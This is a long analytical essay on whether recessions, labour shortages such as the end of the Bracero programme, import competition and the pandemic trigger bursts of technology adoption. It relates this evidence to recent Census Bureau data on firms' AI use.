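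Routine jobs made up 58 percent of employment in the period of the recessions that ended in 1970 and 1975, but 97 percent of all job losses in those recessions. They used to come back during recoveries, but after the 1980s they stopped doing so. After the three earlier recessions that Jaimovich and Siu studied, which ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982, total employment began to recover within an average of four months of the low point. After the three later ones, it kept falling for an average of 21 months even though output was growing again, which economists call a jobless recovery. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that if routine jobs had recovered as they used to, total employment would have begun to recover within five to seven months each time.

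These figures count job losses, which are not a direct measure of adoption. A firm may cut jobs because orders have fallen, because it is closing, or because a supplier abroad can do the work. Even when technology makes a worker dispensable, the firm may have adopted it years before cutting the job. A firm can also adopt a technology and keep all of its staff.

Automation at a steady pace could also produce the same stepwise pattern. Suppose automation eliminates 1 percent of routine jobs every year, and each recession eliminates another 8 percent, which growing demand restores at 1 percent a year over the next eight years. During the recovery, these gains offset the losses from automation, and employment stays flat. All the lasting job losses then seem to happen in recessions, even though automation eliminates jobs at the same rate throughout.

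However, the example assumes a slow recovery, which fits the data poorly. Output took about seven months on average to regain half of its loss in the three earlier recessions, and only slightly longer, nine months, in the three later ones. Employers were soon producing more again without rehiring the people they had dismissed. After the 1982 recession, the median state that had been in recession regained 141 percent of its lost routine jobs within two years. A rebound of that size would have been visible in the 1990s or 2000s even against a decline of 1 percent a year. Firms seem to have changed how they used labour during or soon after the later recessions, but the figures do not show whether new technology, old technology or foreign suppliers made the change possible.

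Another objection is that the pattern reflects the industries that employ routine workers. Foote and Ryan (2015), in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, found that middle-skill jobs have traditionally been more cyclical than others, partly because volatile industries employ so many middle-skill workers. If industries such as construction and manufacturing shrink in every recession, routine jobs will shrink with them whether or not firms are automating.

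Jaimovich and Siu tested one version of this objection, that manufacturing alone explains jobless recoveries. Manufacturing accounted for 37 percent of the fall in routine employment since 1990 and construction for 6 percent, so more than half came from the rest of the economy. They also recalculated the recoveries as if manufacturing employment had bounced back as it did before the mid-1980s. Two years after the 2001 and 2009 recessions ended, total employment would still have been below its level at the low point of each recession. These results are a good reply to the claim about manufacturing, but they are less effective against the broader point that routine jobs are sensitive to the business cycle in every industry. That sensitivity makes routine job losses in a recession a poor guide to the timing of automation, and the failure to rehire afterward is better evidence.

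Kopytov and colleagues used their model to estimate how much of the fall in the routine share of employment during the Great Recession the pit-stop mechanism could explain. The share fell by 1.9 percentage points between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008. In the model, it falls by 1.43 points in a recession of that size, compared with 0.61 without one. The effect is therefore large enough to matter, but the exercise cannot show that the mechanism was operating, because the model assumes it. In the model, the recession also changed only the timing of the decline, since the routine share would have reached its actual level by 2012 without it.

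The simulated burst is also small compared with the diffusion speeds in the previous section's example, which were 2 for the fast technology and 0.5 for the slow one. In the model, the recession causes about 3.5 of every 100 firms to stop producing with the old technology. Even if all of them succeeded in switching at once, and half of all firms had already switched, diffusion speed would rise by only about 0.14 for one year.

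### Job postings and investment after 2008

*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn 2016, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2018) came closer to observing what firms did. It used a database of nearly all online US job postings to compare metropolitan areas where the Great Recession was severe with those where it was milder. If recessions only reduce hiring, employers in the harder-hit areas should post fewer vacancies but describe the jobs in much the same way, whereas the jobs themselves should change if recessions lead firms to reorganise around new technology.

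Employers raised their skill requirements more in the harder-hit areas, and the difference persisted at least until the end of 2015, by which time local economies had recovered. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, which summarises an early version of the study, attributes most of the increase to the same firms asking for more skill in the same occupations, rather than to low-skill firms disappearing or employers advertising different kinds of jobs.

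Hershbein and Kahn thought it unlikely that their results came from employers asking for degrees simply because applicants were plentiful. Such employers should have relaxed their demands once applicants became scarce, but the employers in the study did not. The effect was also strongest in routine office and sales jobs, where wages grew relative to those in other jobs. Employers who were merely taking advantage of a weak labour market would not have needed to pay more.

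The investment results are the most relevant to adoption. Skill requirements rose more in metropolitan areas where capital investment rose more. Similarly, the publicly traded companies that raised their requirements most also added most to their capital stock over the same period. The Upjohn Institute describes the work as the first direct evidence that the Great Recession led firms to adopt new technology.

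Hershbein and Kahn's evidence of faster technology adoption is not quite direct. A larger capital stock can mean new software, but it can also mean more of the equipment a firm already had, and job postings show what employers want from applicants but not which tools they will use. Comparing areas also doesn't show whether adoption sped up nationally. If the recession slowed investment everywhere, but firms in hard-hit areas reorganised more than others, Hershbein and Kahn would still have found a difference. They do establish fairly well that many firms changed the content of routine jobs after a severe local downturn and did not change it back.

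### Counting the firms that adopt

Counting adopters gives the opposite result. Anzoategui and colleagues, whose definition of diffusion speed the previous section used, collected yearly figures from 1947 to 2003 on the share of companies that had adopted each of 26 production technologies, for a total of 327 observations. The data track 21 technologies in the United Kingdom, including tunnel kilns, shuttleless looms and computer typesetting, and five in the United States, including CT scanners and three-dimensional design software.

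Since diffusion is usually fastest early on, a simple comparison of booms and recessions could mislead if more of the technologies happened to be young in one than in the other. Anzoategui and colleagues therefore estimated the equation

speed = technology's own average + effect of its age + β × output gap + error,

where the output gap is the distance of GDP per person from its trend. If firms adopted faster in downturns, β would be negative. The estimates ranged from 3.6 to 4.1, depending on the form of the equation, and they were statistically significant each time. The researchers found no significant difference between American and British technologies.

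With output 3 percent below trend, diffusion speed falls by 0.03 × 3.6, or about 0.11 a year, so a technology that normally spreads at 0.5 would slow to 0.39. If output stayed that low for two years, the rollout would lose 0.22 of the 2.94 it needs to go from 5 to 50 percent adoption, and would take about five months at normal speed to make up the loss. An ordinary recession would therefore slightly lengthen the time for safety work. In a slump as deep as the one Kopytov and colleagues simulated, with output about 10 percent lower, the same calculation gives a fall of 0.36 or more, which would slow the technology to 0.14 or less.

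In these estimates, the age of the technology and the output gap together explain only 11 to 13 percent of the year-to-year variation in how fast a technology spreads, so most of it has other causes. The output gap also includes swings that last longer than a normal business cycle, and some of the effect may reflect long periods of slow growth rather than recessions. Most of the technologies are industrial machines that firms had to buy and install. Cloud software with a monthly fee requires much less cash upfront, so its adoption should be less sensitive to credit.

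More recent data on internet technologies suggest a larger effect, though for only three measures. Anzoategui and colleagues looked at the shares of British firms that had broadband, that made at least 1 percent of their purchases online, and that made at least 1 percent of their sales online. During the downturn of 2008 and 2009, the average diffusion speed of the three fell by 75 percent, then recovered only to about 10 percent below its average. In the United States, the fees that companies paid to license new technologies also fell markedly in the Great Recession.

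In the British series, something close to an adoption burst came in good times. Diffusion speed was 86 percent above its average in 2004 and 74 percent below it in 2009, a sevenfold difference. Among four American technologies that Anzoategui and colleagues followed from 1981 to 2003, adoption was slowest in the deep recession of 1981–82 and sped up notably in the boom of the late 1990s. If bursts of first-time adoption threaten the safety window, these figures are a reason to watch for them in booms, when firms have money to spend and sales to justify spending it.

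### Outside the United States

If recessions generally cause firms to automate, the pattern that Jaimovich and Siu found should also appear in other rich countries, where routine jobs have declined for similar reasons. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) looked for this pattern in 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries in each. They tested whether employment recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, and whether the slowdown was greater in industries with more routine work.

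In the United States, recoveries in hours worked weakened more in industries with more routine work. Compared with earlier recoveries, growth in the first year after a recession was about two percentage points lower for each standard deviation of routine intensity (roughly the gap between an average industry and one clearly more routine than most). Across all 17 countries, the figure was about 0.3 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Industries where robots could replace more of the work did not recover more slowly after 1985 either. Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology is probably not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States.

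Jaimovich and Siu interpret the international evidence somewhat differently. They found that in 14 Western European countries, employment used to grow in the first year after a recession, but since 1990 it has on average continued to fall, with no comparable change in output. Part of the disagreement may arise because they compared the job gains in each recovery with the losses in the preceding recession, while Graetz and Michaels measured growth alone. But the European test does not separate routine jobs from others, and Jaimovich and Siu say that the link between jobless recoveries and routine work outside the United States needs further study.

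Rabensteiner and Guschanski followed routine employment in 15 Western European countries from 2003 to 2015 and compared industries by how much output they lost between 2007 and 2009. Routine jobs were declining overall, but they declined more slowly in the industries that the recession had damaged most. Being in a badly affected industry (the 90th percentile) rather than a mildly affected one (the 10th) raised the annual growth of routine employment by about two percentage points. To check that other events in Europe weren't responsible, they also predicted each industry's losses from those of the same industry in the United States.

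The badly affected industries also cut investment, including in information technology, relative to the others, and their use of computers at work fell. The demand and uncertainty arguments predict this. The pattern is hard to explain as a quirk of employment data, because jobs, spending and computer use all moved in the same direction.

Rabensteiner and Guschanski suggest that labour law explains much of the contrast with the United States, because reorganising during a recession costs firms less where they can dismiss people easily than where employment protection is strict. They report in their abstract that routine employment fell more sharply in less regulated labour markets, which fits this explanation. However, they state the opposite in one sentence of their introduction, apparently by mistake, so the explanation deserves less confidence than the main result.

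### First adoption and reorganisation

The American findings conflict less than they seem to if the studies measured different decisions. Anzoategui and colleagues counted companies that took up a technology for the first time. Jaimovich and Siu counted jobs, and Hershbein and Kahn examined the content of jobs. Both the number and content of jobs change when a firm reorganises around technology it may already own. In a recession, fewer firms might buy a technology for the first time, while firms that bought it in the preceding boom reorganise their work and employ fewer people.

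Kopytov and colleagues cite studies in which businesses took several years to adopt computer technology fully, so many firms will enter any recession with systems they only partly use, which leaves them plenty to reorganise. A slump also affects the decision to buy technology differently from the decision to reorganise around it. A first purchase needs cash or credit, and the buyer has to believe in future sales. Reorganisation may need less money, but it takes the time of experienced staff, who have more to spare when business is slow.

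Some of the best support for this explanation comes from a footnote in which Graetz and Michaels report that the use of information and communications technology, like that of other capital, grows more in good times. This pattern did not weaken after 1985, even in the United States, so American firms shed routine jobs in recessions without generally speeding up their use of computers and software. The comparison between countries fits this explanation too. First adoption of technologies slowed in downturns in both Britain and the United States, but the permanent loss of routine jobs in recessions is much clearer in the United States, where firms can dismiss workers more easily. Kopytov and colleagues also cite a study which found that Spanish manufacturers reorganised more often in bad times and shifted towards white-collar jobs when they did.

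Other findings fit this explanation less well. In Hershbein and Kahn's data, the companies that raised their skill requirements most also added most to their capital, so they were not just making better use of what they had. They may have bought more of a familiar technology, but if they bought something new, that would contradict the explanation. Kopytov and colleagues also report that US investment in software and information-processing equipment fell much less in the Great Recession than construction did. This investment still fell, but the smaller drop suggests that demand and credit problems hold back software less than they hold back buildings.

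The European evidence is a bigger problem for this explanation. In the industries that Rabensteiner and Guschanski found were worst affected, firms cut their IT spending, as expected, but kept more of their routine workers and used computers less. Reorganisation there seems to have slowed along with investment. The explanation holds only if labour law determines whether firms reorganise in a slump. Electrification does not support it either, since American factory owners did most of their rebuilding in the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment.

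This reconciliation is plausible for the United States since the 1980s but doubtful as a general rule. A proper test would follow the same firms from their first purchase of a technology to the reorganisation around it, and none of these studies did that. The evidence on first adoption is firmer because it measures adoption directly over more than half a century, and it goes against the claim that recessions set off bursts of adoption.

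Anyone who forecasts that a recession would speed up AI adoption therefore needs to specify which decision they mean. On the historical evidence, a recession would probably reduce the number of firms that start using AI, but it could increase how much existing users depend on it. An insurer might already have an AI system that drafts claims decisions for clerks to review. If its income falls, it could dismiss half the clerks and let the system decide simpler claims without review. Measured diffusion speed would not change, because the insurer already used AI. But the safety window for that use could close within a few months, and some of the people who knew how the system fails would have lost their jobs.

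A recession could also delay first adoption and then be followed by a surge. Tewari's model covers a single company, but many companies may be waiting for the same news about the economy or AI, and they could all commit soon after it arrives. The evidence from after 2009 is mixed. Worldwide shipments of industrial robots dipped in 2009 and then grew faster than before, which Kopytov and colleagues interpret as a rise in adoption after the recession. But British firms' adoption of internet technologies never returned to its earlier average speed, so firms that had waited did not catch up in a surge.

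A company that runs a pilot while it waits can learn something about failures before it commits, but how much of that knowledge stays useful depends on the pilot. In Tewari's example, a pilot built around a single model's current interface may impress people but produce little knowledge that applies to the next model. Measuring how often the system makes mistakes on the company's own cases, and deciding which exceptions need human judgment, would still be useful when the model changes.

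## Whether competition and labour costs set off adoption

A sudden labour shortage shows more clearly than a recession whether an outside event can set off adoption, because customers still want the product while the old way of making it becomes expensive. The best-documented shortage of this kind began on American farms at the end of 1964.

### The end of the Bracero programme

For most of the period from 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico allowed American farmers to hire Mexican labourers, called braceros, on contracts that typically lasted six weeks to six months. The programme grew to almost half a million workers a year. The Kennedy administration made braceros more expensive to hire from March 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The aim was to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers.

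*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) tested whether this worked. It collected archival figures on the number of braceros in each state, and compared states by the share of seasonal farm workers who were braceros in 1955. In the six most exposed states, which included California and Texas, the share averaged about a third. According to the paper's model, losing a third of the workforce should have raised farm wages by about 13 percent if farmers had kept the same equipment, methods and output. But wages in the exposed states rose no faster than elsewhere, and farmers there did not hire noticeably more Americans.

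Clemens and colleagues conclude that farmers mechanised where they could and otherwise grew less. Compared with other states, the exposed states' tomato and cotton production fell only slightly and briefly. Their production of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers, for which no comparable machines were available, fell a lot and stayed down. These results don't rule out every other explanation. Unauthorised workers could have replaced the braceros, for example, but the US Border Patrol caught hardly more Mexicans in the next few years than before.

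### The tomato harvester

No job employed more braceros than picking tomatoes. *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) reports that they made up 85 percent of California's peak tomato workforce in 1963. A machine that could do the work was already on sale. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, had started on it in 1949. They also needed a new tomato, and *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*, in the magazine Soundings, describes how Hanna tested his varieties by throwing the fruit onto a road. Two thousand farmers and others watched a prototype at work in September 1960, and growers began using the first 25 machines a year later. The harvester cut the plants, shook off the tomatoes and carried them past a dozen workers, who rode on the machine and picked out the bad ones. It reduced harvest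 labour per ton by 60 percent, according to Choices (2012), an agricultural economics magazine.

Runsten and LeVeen give the share of California's canning tomatoes that machines harvested each year. The speeds in the table use the same formula as the earlier examples, but with shares of the crop instead of shares of growers.

| Harvest | Picked by machine | Diffusion speed since the previous harvest |
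|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5% | |
| 1962 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 1963 | 1.3% | 0 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 20% | 1.9 |
| 1966 | 70% | 2.2 |
| 1967 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 1968 | 92% | 1.1 |
| 1969 | 98% | 1.4 |
| 1970 | 100% | |

The average speed of adoption was about 0.7 from 1961 to 1964, 2.1 over the next two harvests, and 1.0 from 1966 to 1969. The middle period was clearly an adoption burst, with the share of the crop harvested by machine rising from 5 to 50 percent in roughly a year and a half. The burst closely resembles the late, fast technology in the worked example of the safety window, which had a speed of 2.

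At the earlier speed, machines would have reached half of the crop in about 1969 instead of 1966. The end of the programme therefore seems to have brought adoption forward by around three years. This is a rough estimate, because the earlier speed is based on fewer than 100 machines.

California growers may have adopted the harvester simply because it became good enough in 1965. Engineers were redesigning it until 1964, so the timing alone cannot exclude this. Clemens and colleagues therefore compared California with Ohio, the only other state for which they found yearly figures. Ohio had hardly used braceros, and its growers did not quickly buy harvesters in the mid-1960s. *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments* (Brandt and French, 1981) reports that hand picking was still the most common method in the Midwest and East even around 1980. Ohio is an imperfect comparison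 because its farms and growing conditions differ from California's, but anyone who attributes adoption purely to technical improvement would have to explain why the machine became good enough in only one of the two states.

Wages also suggest a labour shortage. The average pay of California's tomato workers rose by 26 percent between 1964 and 1965, while farm wages nationally rose by about 4 percent. This is compatible with the finding that overall farm wages rose no faster in the exposed states, because tomato pickers were a small part of the farm workforce. Studies cited by Runsten and LeVeen put the saving from machine harvesting at $5.41 to $7.47 per ton, including the cost of the machine. That was substantial compared with the $25 to $35 per ton that growers received in those years.

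Growers could not switch to machine harvesting alone, because nearly all of them sold under contract to canners, who specified the seed variety and fruit quality. To take machine-picked tomatoes, a cannery had to accept bulk containers, wash and sort more, and change its hours. Runsten and LeVeen argue that the canners' consent was essential, and that the loss of the braceros made them give it. Some canners then bought harvesters and leased them to growers, while others looked for new growers willing to buy the machines. A few large customers could similarly delay or enable the use of an AI system by hundreds of suppliers.

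The shock was expected. Congress was openly discussing an end to the programme in 1959, and the tomato growers' association responded by paying for a crash research effort. The expected shortage helped to get the machine ready but did much less for adoption, since machines picked only 3.5 percent of the crop in the last harvest before the programme ended. Anyone who had relied on growing use as a warning would have had one more season to prepare.

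Growers also bought the harvester before its developers had solved its known problems. The new tomatoes were still too soft and ripened too unevenly, so growers lost a large part of their yield. Breeders did not solve this until after 1970, when machines were already picking the whole crop. Farmers can try a new variety only once a year, so they could not apply what they learned from the 1965 harvest until 1966, when machines picked 70 percent of the crop. The losses were financial, and growers evidently thought them worth bearing. But the losses show that growers considered the harvester ready once it was better than hand picking, which had just become a worse option.

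### The same shock without a ready machine

Other Californian crops lost their braceros on the same day. Runsten and LeVeen followed several of them, and the outcomes differed a great deal.

| Crop | Braceros' share of peak labour, 1963 | Machinery in 1964 | What growers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canning tomatoes | 85% | Harvester in limited use | Mechanised within a few harvests |
| Lemons | 72% | Tree shakers that spoiled too much fruit | Employed fewer, faster pickers |
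| Lettuce | 69% | A test model that cost more than hand labour | Employed steady crews of former braceros |
| Strawberries | 67% | None | Raised yields, brought back sharecropping |
| Asparagus | 56% | None | Stopped growing the white kind in California |
| Sugar beets (thinning) | 49% | Thinning machines and precision planters | Mechanised slowly |

A nearly ready machine can still fall well short of what growers need, as the lettuce harvester did. Heads of lettuce ripen at different times, so a harvester has to judge each one. Engineers had built a machine that could do this by late 1964, but it was fragile, could not trim the heads, and required more spending on labour than picking by hand. Growers instead helped reliable braceros become legal residents and gave them higher pay and work for most of the year. In 1976, lettuce took 56 percent less labour per unit of output than in 1963,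 although it was still harvested without a machine. Lemon growers did something similar. One of their associations went from 8,517 pickers in 1965 to 3,335 in 1972 while picking about 60 percent more boxes.

In the terms used for recessions, these growers reorganised without adopting machines. When labour suddenly becomes scarce, firms are under pressure to use less of it, and machines are only one way to do that.

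Sixty years of intermittent worry about labour have not produced a strawberry harvester that growers would buy in large numbers, because no machine can yet pick the soft fruit quickly. California's crop fell by 22 percent in 1965, but it was above its old level by 1968, because yields rose and growers found new ways to recruit pickers. The lasting decline that Clemens and colleagues found is relative to states without braceros. Lohmar (2025) estimates that an acre of strawberries still takes about 2,500 hours of labour a year, more than 2,100 of them for the harvest. *Robotic strawberry harvest is promising but will need improved technology* (Delbridge, 2021) found that robots were not yet economically feasible even for large growers.

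The closest comparison is between canning tomatoes and fresh tomatoes, which the harvester was too rough to pick. According to Runsten and LeVeen, hand labour per unit of output fell by 79 percent for canning tomatoes between 1963 and 1976 and did not fall at all for fresh ones. Growers of both raised the same plant in the same state and faced the same shock, and the main difference was whether a machine could handle the fruit.

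The technology had to be ready before adoption could surge in these crops, and for tomatoes the shock largely determined when it did. But a ready technology and a shock were not always enough. Machines for thinning sugar beets had been technically feasible for two decades, and about 40 percent of American farms already used mechanised thinning and weeding. Yet Californian growers still did 40 percent of their thinning by hand in 1976. Thinning takes place in spring, when farms had little other work to offer, so workers were easier to find. Runsten and LeVeen also believe that the arrival of unauthorised workers slowed mechanisation.

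Adoption did not always need a shock either. The share of American upland cotton harvested by machine rose from 8 percent in 1950 to 78 percent in 1964, so most of the change happened while braceros were plentiful and before the programme ended. Labour supply still influenced the pace, as Clemens and colleagues found that cotton farmers mechanised more slowly in states and years with more braceros.

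### The Mississippi flood of 1927

The Mississippi flood of 1927 also reduced the supply of farm labour, but without any change in policy. It covered large parts of the American South, where white landowners relied on poorly paid black workers. Many of these workers left the flooded counties and did not return. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared those counties with similar ones nearby that had stayed dry. Landowners in the flooded counties modernised more and came to use more capital relative to labour.

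The comparison is strong because where the water went had little to do with which landowners wanted machines. It also supports the view that cheap labour had been holding mechanisation back. Landowners tried to stop their workers from leaving, just as Californian growers later fought to keep the braceros, so machines were the employers' second choice in both places.

But Hornbeck and Naidu describe a gradual change, and the history of cotton machinery suggests why. Mechanical picking was technically possible in the 1920s, but Clemens and colleagues report that it became practical for large numbers of farmers only in the late 1940s, after breeders, chemists and gin makers had adapted the plants, weedkillers and gins. Landowners who lost their workers in 1927 could mechanise some tasks, but had to wait until then to mechanise picking, which needed the most workers. A labour shock can apparently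 drive adoption for years when the technology arrives in stages. That leaves more time to find faults than the two harvests of 1965 and 1966.

### Import competition

Competition could speed up adoption or delay it. A firm whose rivals undercut it may have to modernise to survive, but losing sales may also make it put off new technology, as in a recession. China's exports rose sharply when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and economists used the event to find out which effect was larger.

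Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade induced technical change*, measured patents, information technology and productivity at firms in twelve European countries between 1996 and 2007. Firms hit by Chinese imports may differ from others in many ways, so they used the removal of import quotas on particular products, which exposed some firms to much more competition than others for reasons unrelated to the firms' own plans. They found that technical change sped up in the firms that faced the most competition, and that employment moved towards firms that were already more advanced. In a working-paper version, they estimated that the two effects were about equally large, and attributed about 15 percent of Europe's technological upgrading to them together.

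Only the first effect is adoption in the sense used here. The second still matters for safety because, as more people come to depend on the advanced firms' systems, a fault in those systems could do more harm.

US data showed the opposite for patents. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched three decades of US patents to the companies that owned them. Companies in industries with more import competition had lower sales and profits, spent less on research and produced fewer patents.

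Campbell and Mau (2020), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, then re-examined the European data and found that the result for patents depended on adding one to every firm's patent count. Bloom and colleagues had done this because many firms had no patents in a given year, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Among textile firms, those that lost the protection of quotas averaged 0.72 patents in 2000 and 0.042 in 2005. The others averaged 1.97 and 0.11, so both groups fell by 94 percent. After adding one, the first group falls by 39 percent (from 1.72 to 1.042) and the second by 63 percent (from 2.97 to 1.11). The exposed firms seem to have done better only because they had fewer patents to begin with.

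Bloom and colleagues had also used a method that can handle zeros, but Campbell and Mau found three errors in the code, including that Bloom's team had again added 1. With the errors corrected, more Chinese competition was associated with fewer patents, but there was no clear relationship after controlling for industry.

Patents measure invention rather than adoption, so the European results on information technology are more relevant here. Campbell and Mau examined those results less thoroughly, but report that they, too, would not have survived controls for industry in the main analysis. The evidence that import competition speeds up adoption is therefore weak. The evidence that it slows adoption is not strong either, because the American study does not measure the use of technology.

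These studies of import competition also do not test the situation people fear with AI, in which a bank sees another bank cut its costs with AI agents and rushes to do the same. The Chinese exporters' main advantage was low wages, which a European textile firm could not copy by buying software. A threatened firm has a more obvious reason to adopt a technology when that technology is its rival's advantage.

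### The pandemic

For some weeks in 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic made much of the old way of working impossible, not just expensive. Doctors and patients had been able to talk by video for years, but few did. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance for older people, had mostly restricted payment for remote visits to patients in rural areas. In the spring of 2020, clinics stopped seeing routine patients, the government suspended the restriction, and remote visits became common within weeks. They became less frequent when clinics reopened and many patients returned, but stayed well above their earlier level, especially in mental health care. Office workers took up video meetings just as abruptly, and many later went back to the office for part of the week.

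The technology was ready here as well, and the pandemic determined when doctors adopted it. But officials relaxed the payment rule at the same time, so we can't tell from this case how many doctors would have switched under the old rule. Relaxing a rule in an emergency can cause a surge in adoption that the emergency alone would not have caused.

Tomato growers kept the mechanical harvester while doctors cut back on remote visits, probably because it was harder for the growers to go back. A grower in 1967 had paid for a machine and could no longer hire braceros, whereas a doctor in 2021 had spent little on video calls and still had a waiting room. A shock does not have to be permanent to cause lasting adoption. When labour was short during the Second World War, Californian sugar-beet growers put a prototype harvester to work, and processors accepted badly trimmed beets from it. By the end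 of the war machines harvested the whole Californian crop, and the growers did not return to hand harvesting in peacetime.

A firm can subscribe to most AI tools in a day and cancel in a month, but giving them up becomes harder once it has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

### Lasting bursts, spikes and slowdowns

The cases divide fairly well by how the shock affected the old method and sales. Where labour became scarce but customers kept buying, as with canning tomatoes in 1965 and sugar beets during the war, growers with a workable machine adopted it early and kept it. The flood also had a lasting but more gradual effect. Remote visits rose sharply in the pandemic, then partly fell back. Where the shock mainly reduced sales, as in the recessions that slowed first adoption in Britain and America, firms tended to put off new technology. The American patent results fit this last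 group, though they concern invention rather than adoption.

This pattern comes from a handful of cases, which people remember partly because something dramatic happened in them. The tomato harvester is famous, but few people would remember a labour shortage after which farmers carried on much as before. A reader who collects well-known bursts of adoption will therefore conclude that shocks usually cause them.

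The Bracero programme offers some protection against this error, because it ended for every crop at once, including the less famous ones. Runsten and LeVeen give the braceros' share of peak labour in 1963 for ten Californian crops. The share was about half or more in seven of them, the six in the table above and Valencia oranges. Of these seven, only canning tomatoes went through a clear burst of mechanisation after 1964. Only canning tomatoes and sugar beets had a machine that growers could afford to use, and sugar beets mechanised slowly, so the record for such crops is one burst in two. This count helps correct for the tomato's fame, but two crops are far too few to estimate a probability.

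Other crops may also have mechanised in quick bursts that are now forgotten. Runsten and LeVeen's larger table covers 26 crops. Between 1963 and 1976, hand labour per unit of output fell by 94 percent for carrots and 83 percent for prunes, both more than for canning tomatoes, but did not fall at all for six other crops. The table gives figures only for those two years, so carrot growers may have mechanised in two seasons or in thirteen.

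Researchers' attention is also selective. By the time Campbell and Mau checked the European finding that competition spurs technology, other works had cited it 1,120 times.

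## Whether AI adoption has come in bursts so far

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI roughly every two weeks since September 2023, so its data include the uneventful months that a list of famous cases would leave out. The main weakness of the data is that the United States had no recession in those years, and the best-known forecasts of a sudden shift are about what firms will do during a recession.

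### Forecasts of a sudden shift

In November 2024 Gita Gopinath, then first deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, told a conference in New York that automation's effect on jobs becomes clear in a recession (Confino 2024, *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption*). She argued that companies invest in AI but keep their workers while they are profitable, then lay workers off in a recession, fully automate their tasks and do not rehire when business recovers. She warned policymakers that the absence of job losses in good times did not rule out an "abrupt shift" later.

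The headline refers to a shift in adoption, but in Gopinath's account firms invest in AI before the recession and then suddenly stop employing the people who could do the work without it. This is close to the explanation that best fits the American evidence since the 1980s, which is that firms buy technology in good years and reorganise around it in bad ones. Her forecast could therefore be right even if adoption rises smoothly.

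Two years later the American public broadcaster NPR published a version in which the AI industry itself causes the recession. In *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026), Greg Rosalsky of *Planet Money* notes that AI companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. He cites a J.P. Morgan analysis that found 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the S&P 500 share index's gains since early 2024. If AI companies' profits disappoint, share prices could crash and lead to a recession. Employers might then replace workers with AI, much as routine jobs disappeared around the earlier recessions that Jaimovich and Siu studied. Price competition could ruin the AI companies' investors while making AI cheaper for employers.

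Rosalsky presents this as a possibility and gives reasons to doubt it. The dot-com crash led to a relatively mild recession, firms short of money may invest less in AI, and AI may help workers more than it replaces them. A bust would also hurt AI suppliers, whereas the end of the Bracero programme brought the makers of tomato harvesters more customers. AI companies with large debts might raise their prices or drop unprofitable services just when employers wanted to rely on them.

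### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades and consider the sudden automation of much of the economy implausible, partly because they predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and report in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most of these systems rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer models are harder to validate because they can fail in ways that tests before deployment miss (their example is a tool for detecting sepsis in hospitals). Regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, slows adoption further.

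Elsewhere, the limit is how fast organisations can change. Much of what a firm knows about its own work is known only to its employees and not written down, so a developer can't simply train a system on it. Each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to find out what works by trial and error, and privacy rules restrict how much they can learn from one another. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do, which spreads the change over a longer period. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated the thesis and announced a book on it for 2027.

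Their argument is mainly a reply to people who expect a jump in AI's abilities to cause a jump in its economic effects. It applies less well when an outside event gives many firms a reason to reorganise at the same time. AI could spread slowly for years, as electricity did before factory owners rebuilt in the 1920s, and still cause the abrupt change Gopinath expects in a recession.

### The Census Bureau's figures

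The Census Bureau sends its survey to about 1.2 million businesses in six rotating groups, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts the growth in the year to September 2025 at 68 percent, or 3.9 percentage points. That implies a rise from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent, and a diffusion speed of roughly 0.55.

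On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking instead about AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 17 percent. Most of that jump must come from the new wording, so a chart that joined the two series would misleadingly show adoption nearly doubling within weeks. Allen found that reported use rose by 159 percent in manufacturing but only 47 percent in professional services. A factory that used a chatbot only for marketing emails could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

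*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the Census Bureau's results for the new question. Single surveys are noisy, so the table below averages six at a time, which is enough to include each of the six groups once.

| Two-week periods ending | Average share of firms using AI | Diffusion speed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
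| 8 February to 19 April | 18.9% | 0.3 |
| 3 May to 12 July | 20.8% | 0.5 |
| 26 July to 4 October | 23.3% | 0.6 |

These speeds are far below the speed of 2.1 for the Californian tomato harvests of 1965 and 1966. At a speed of 2, the average would have risen from 20.8 to 29 percent between the last two rows, but it rose to 23.3 percent. The share never rose by more than 1.1 points from one survey to the next, and its largest change was a 1.4-point fall in early February.

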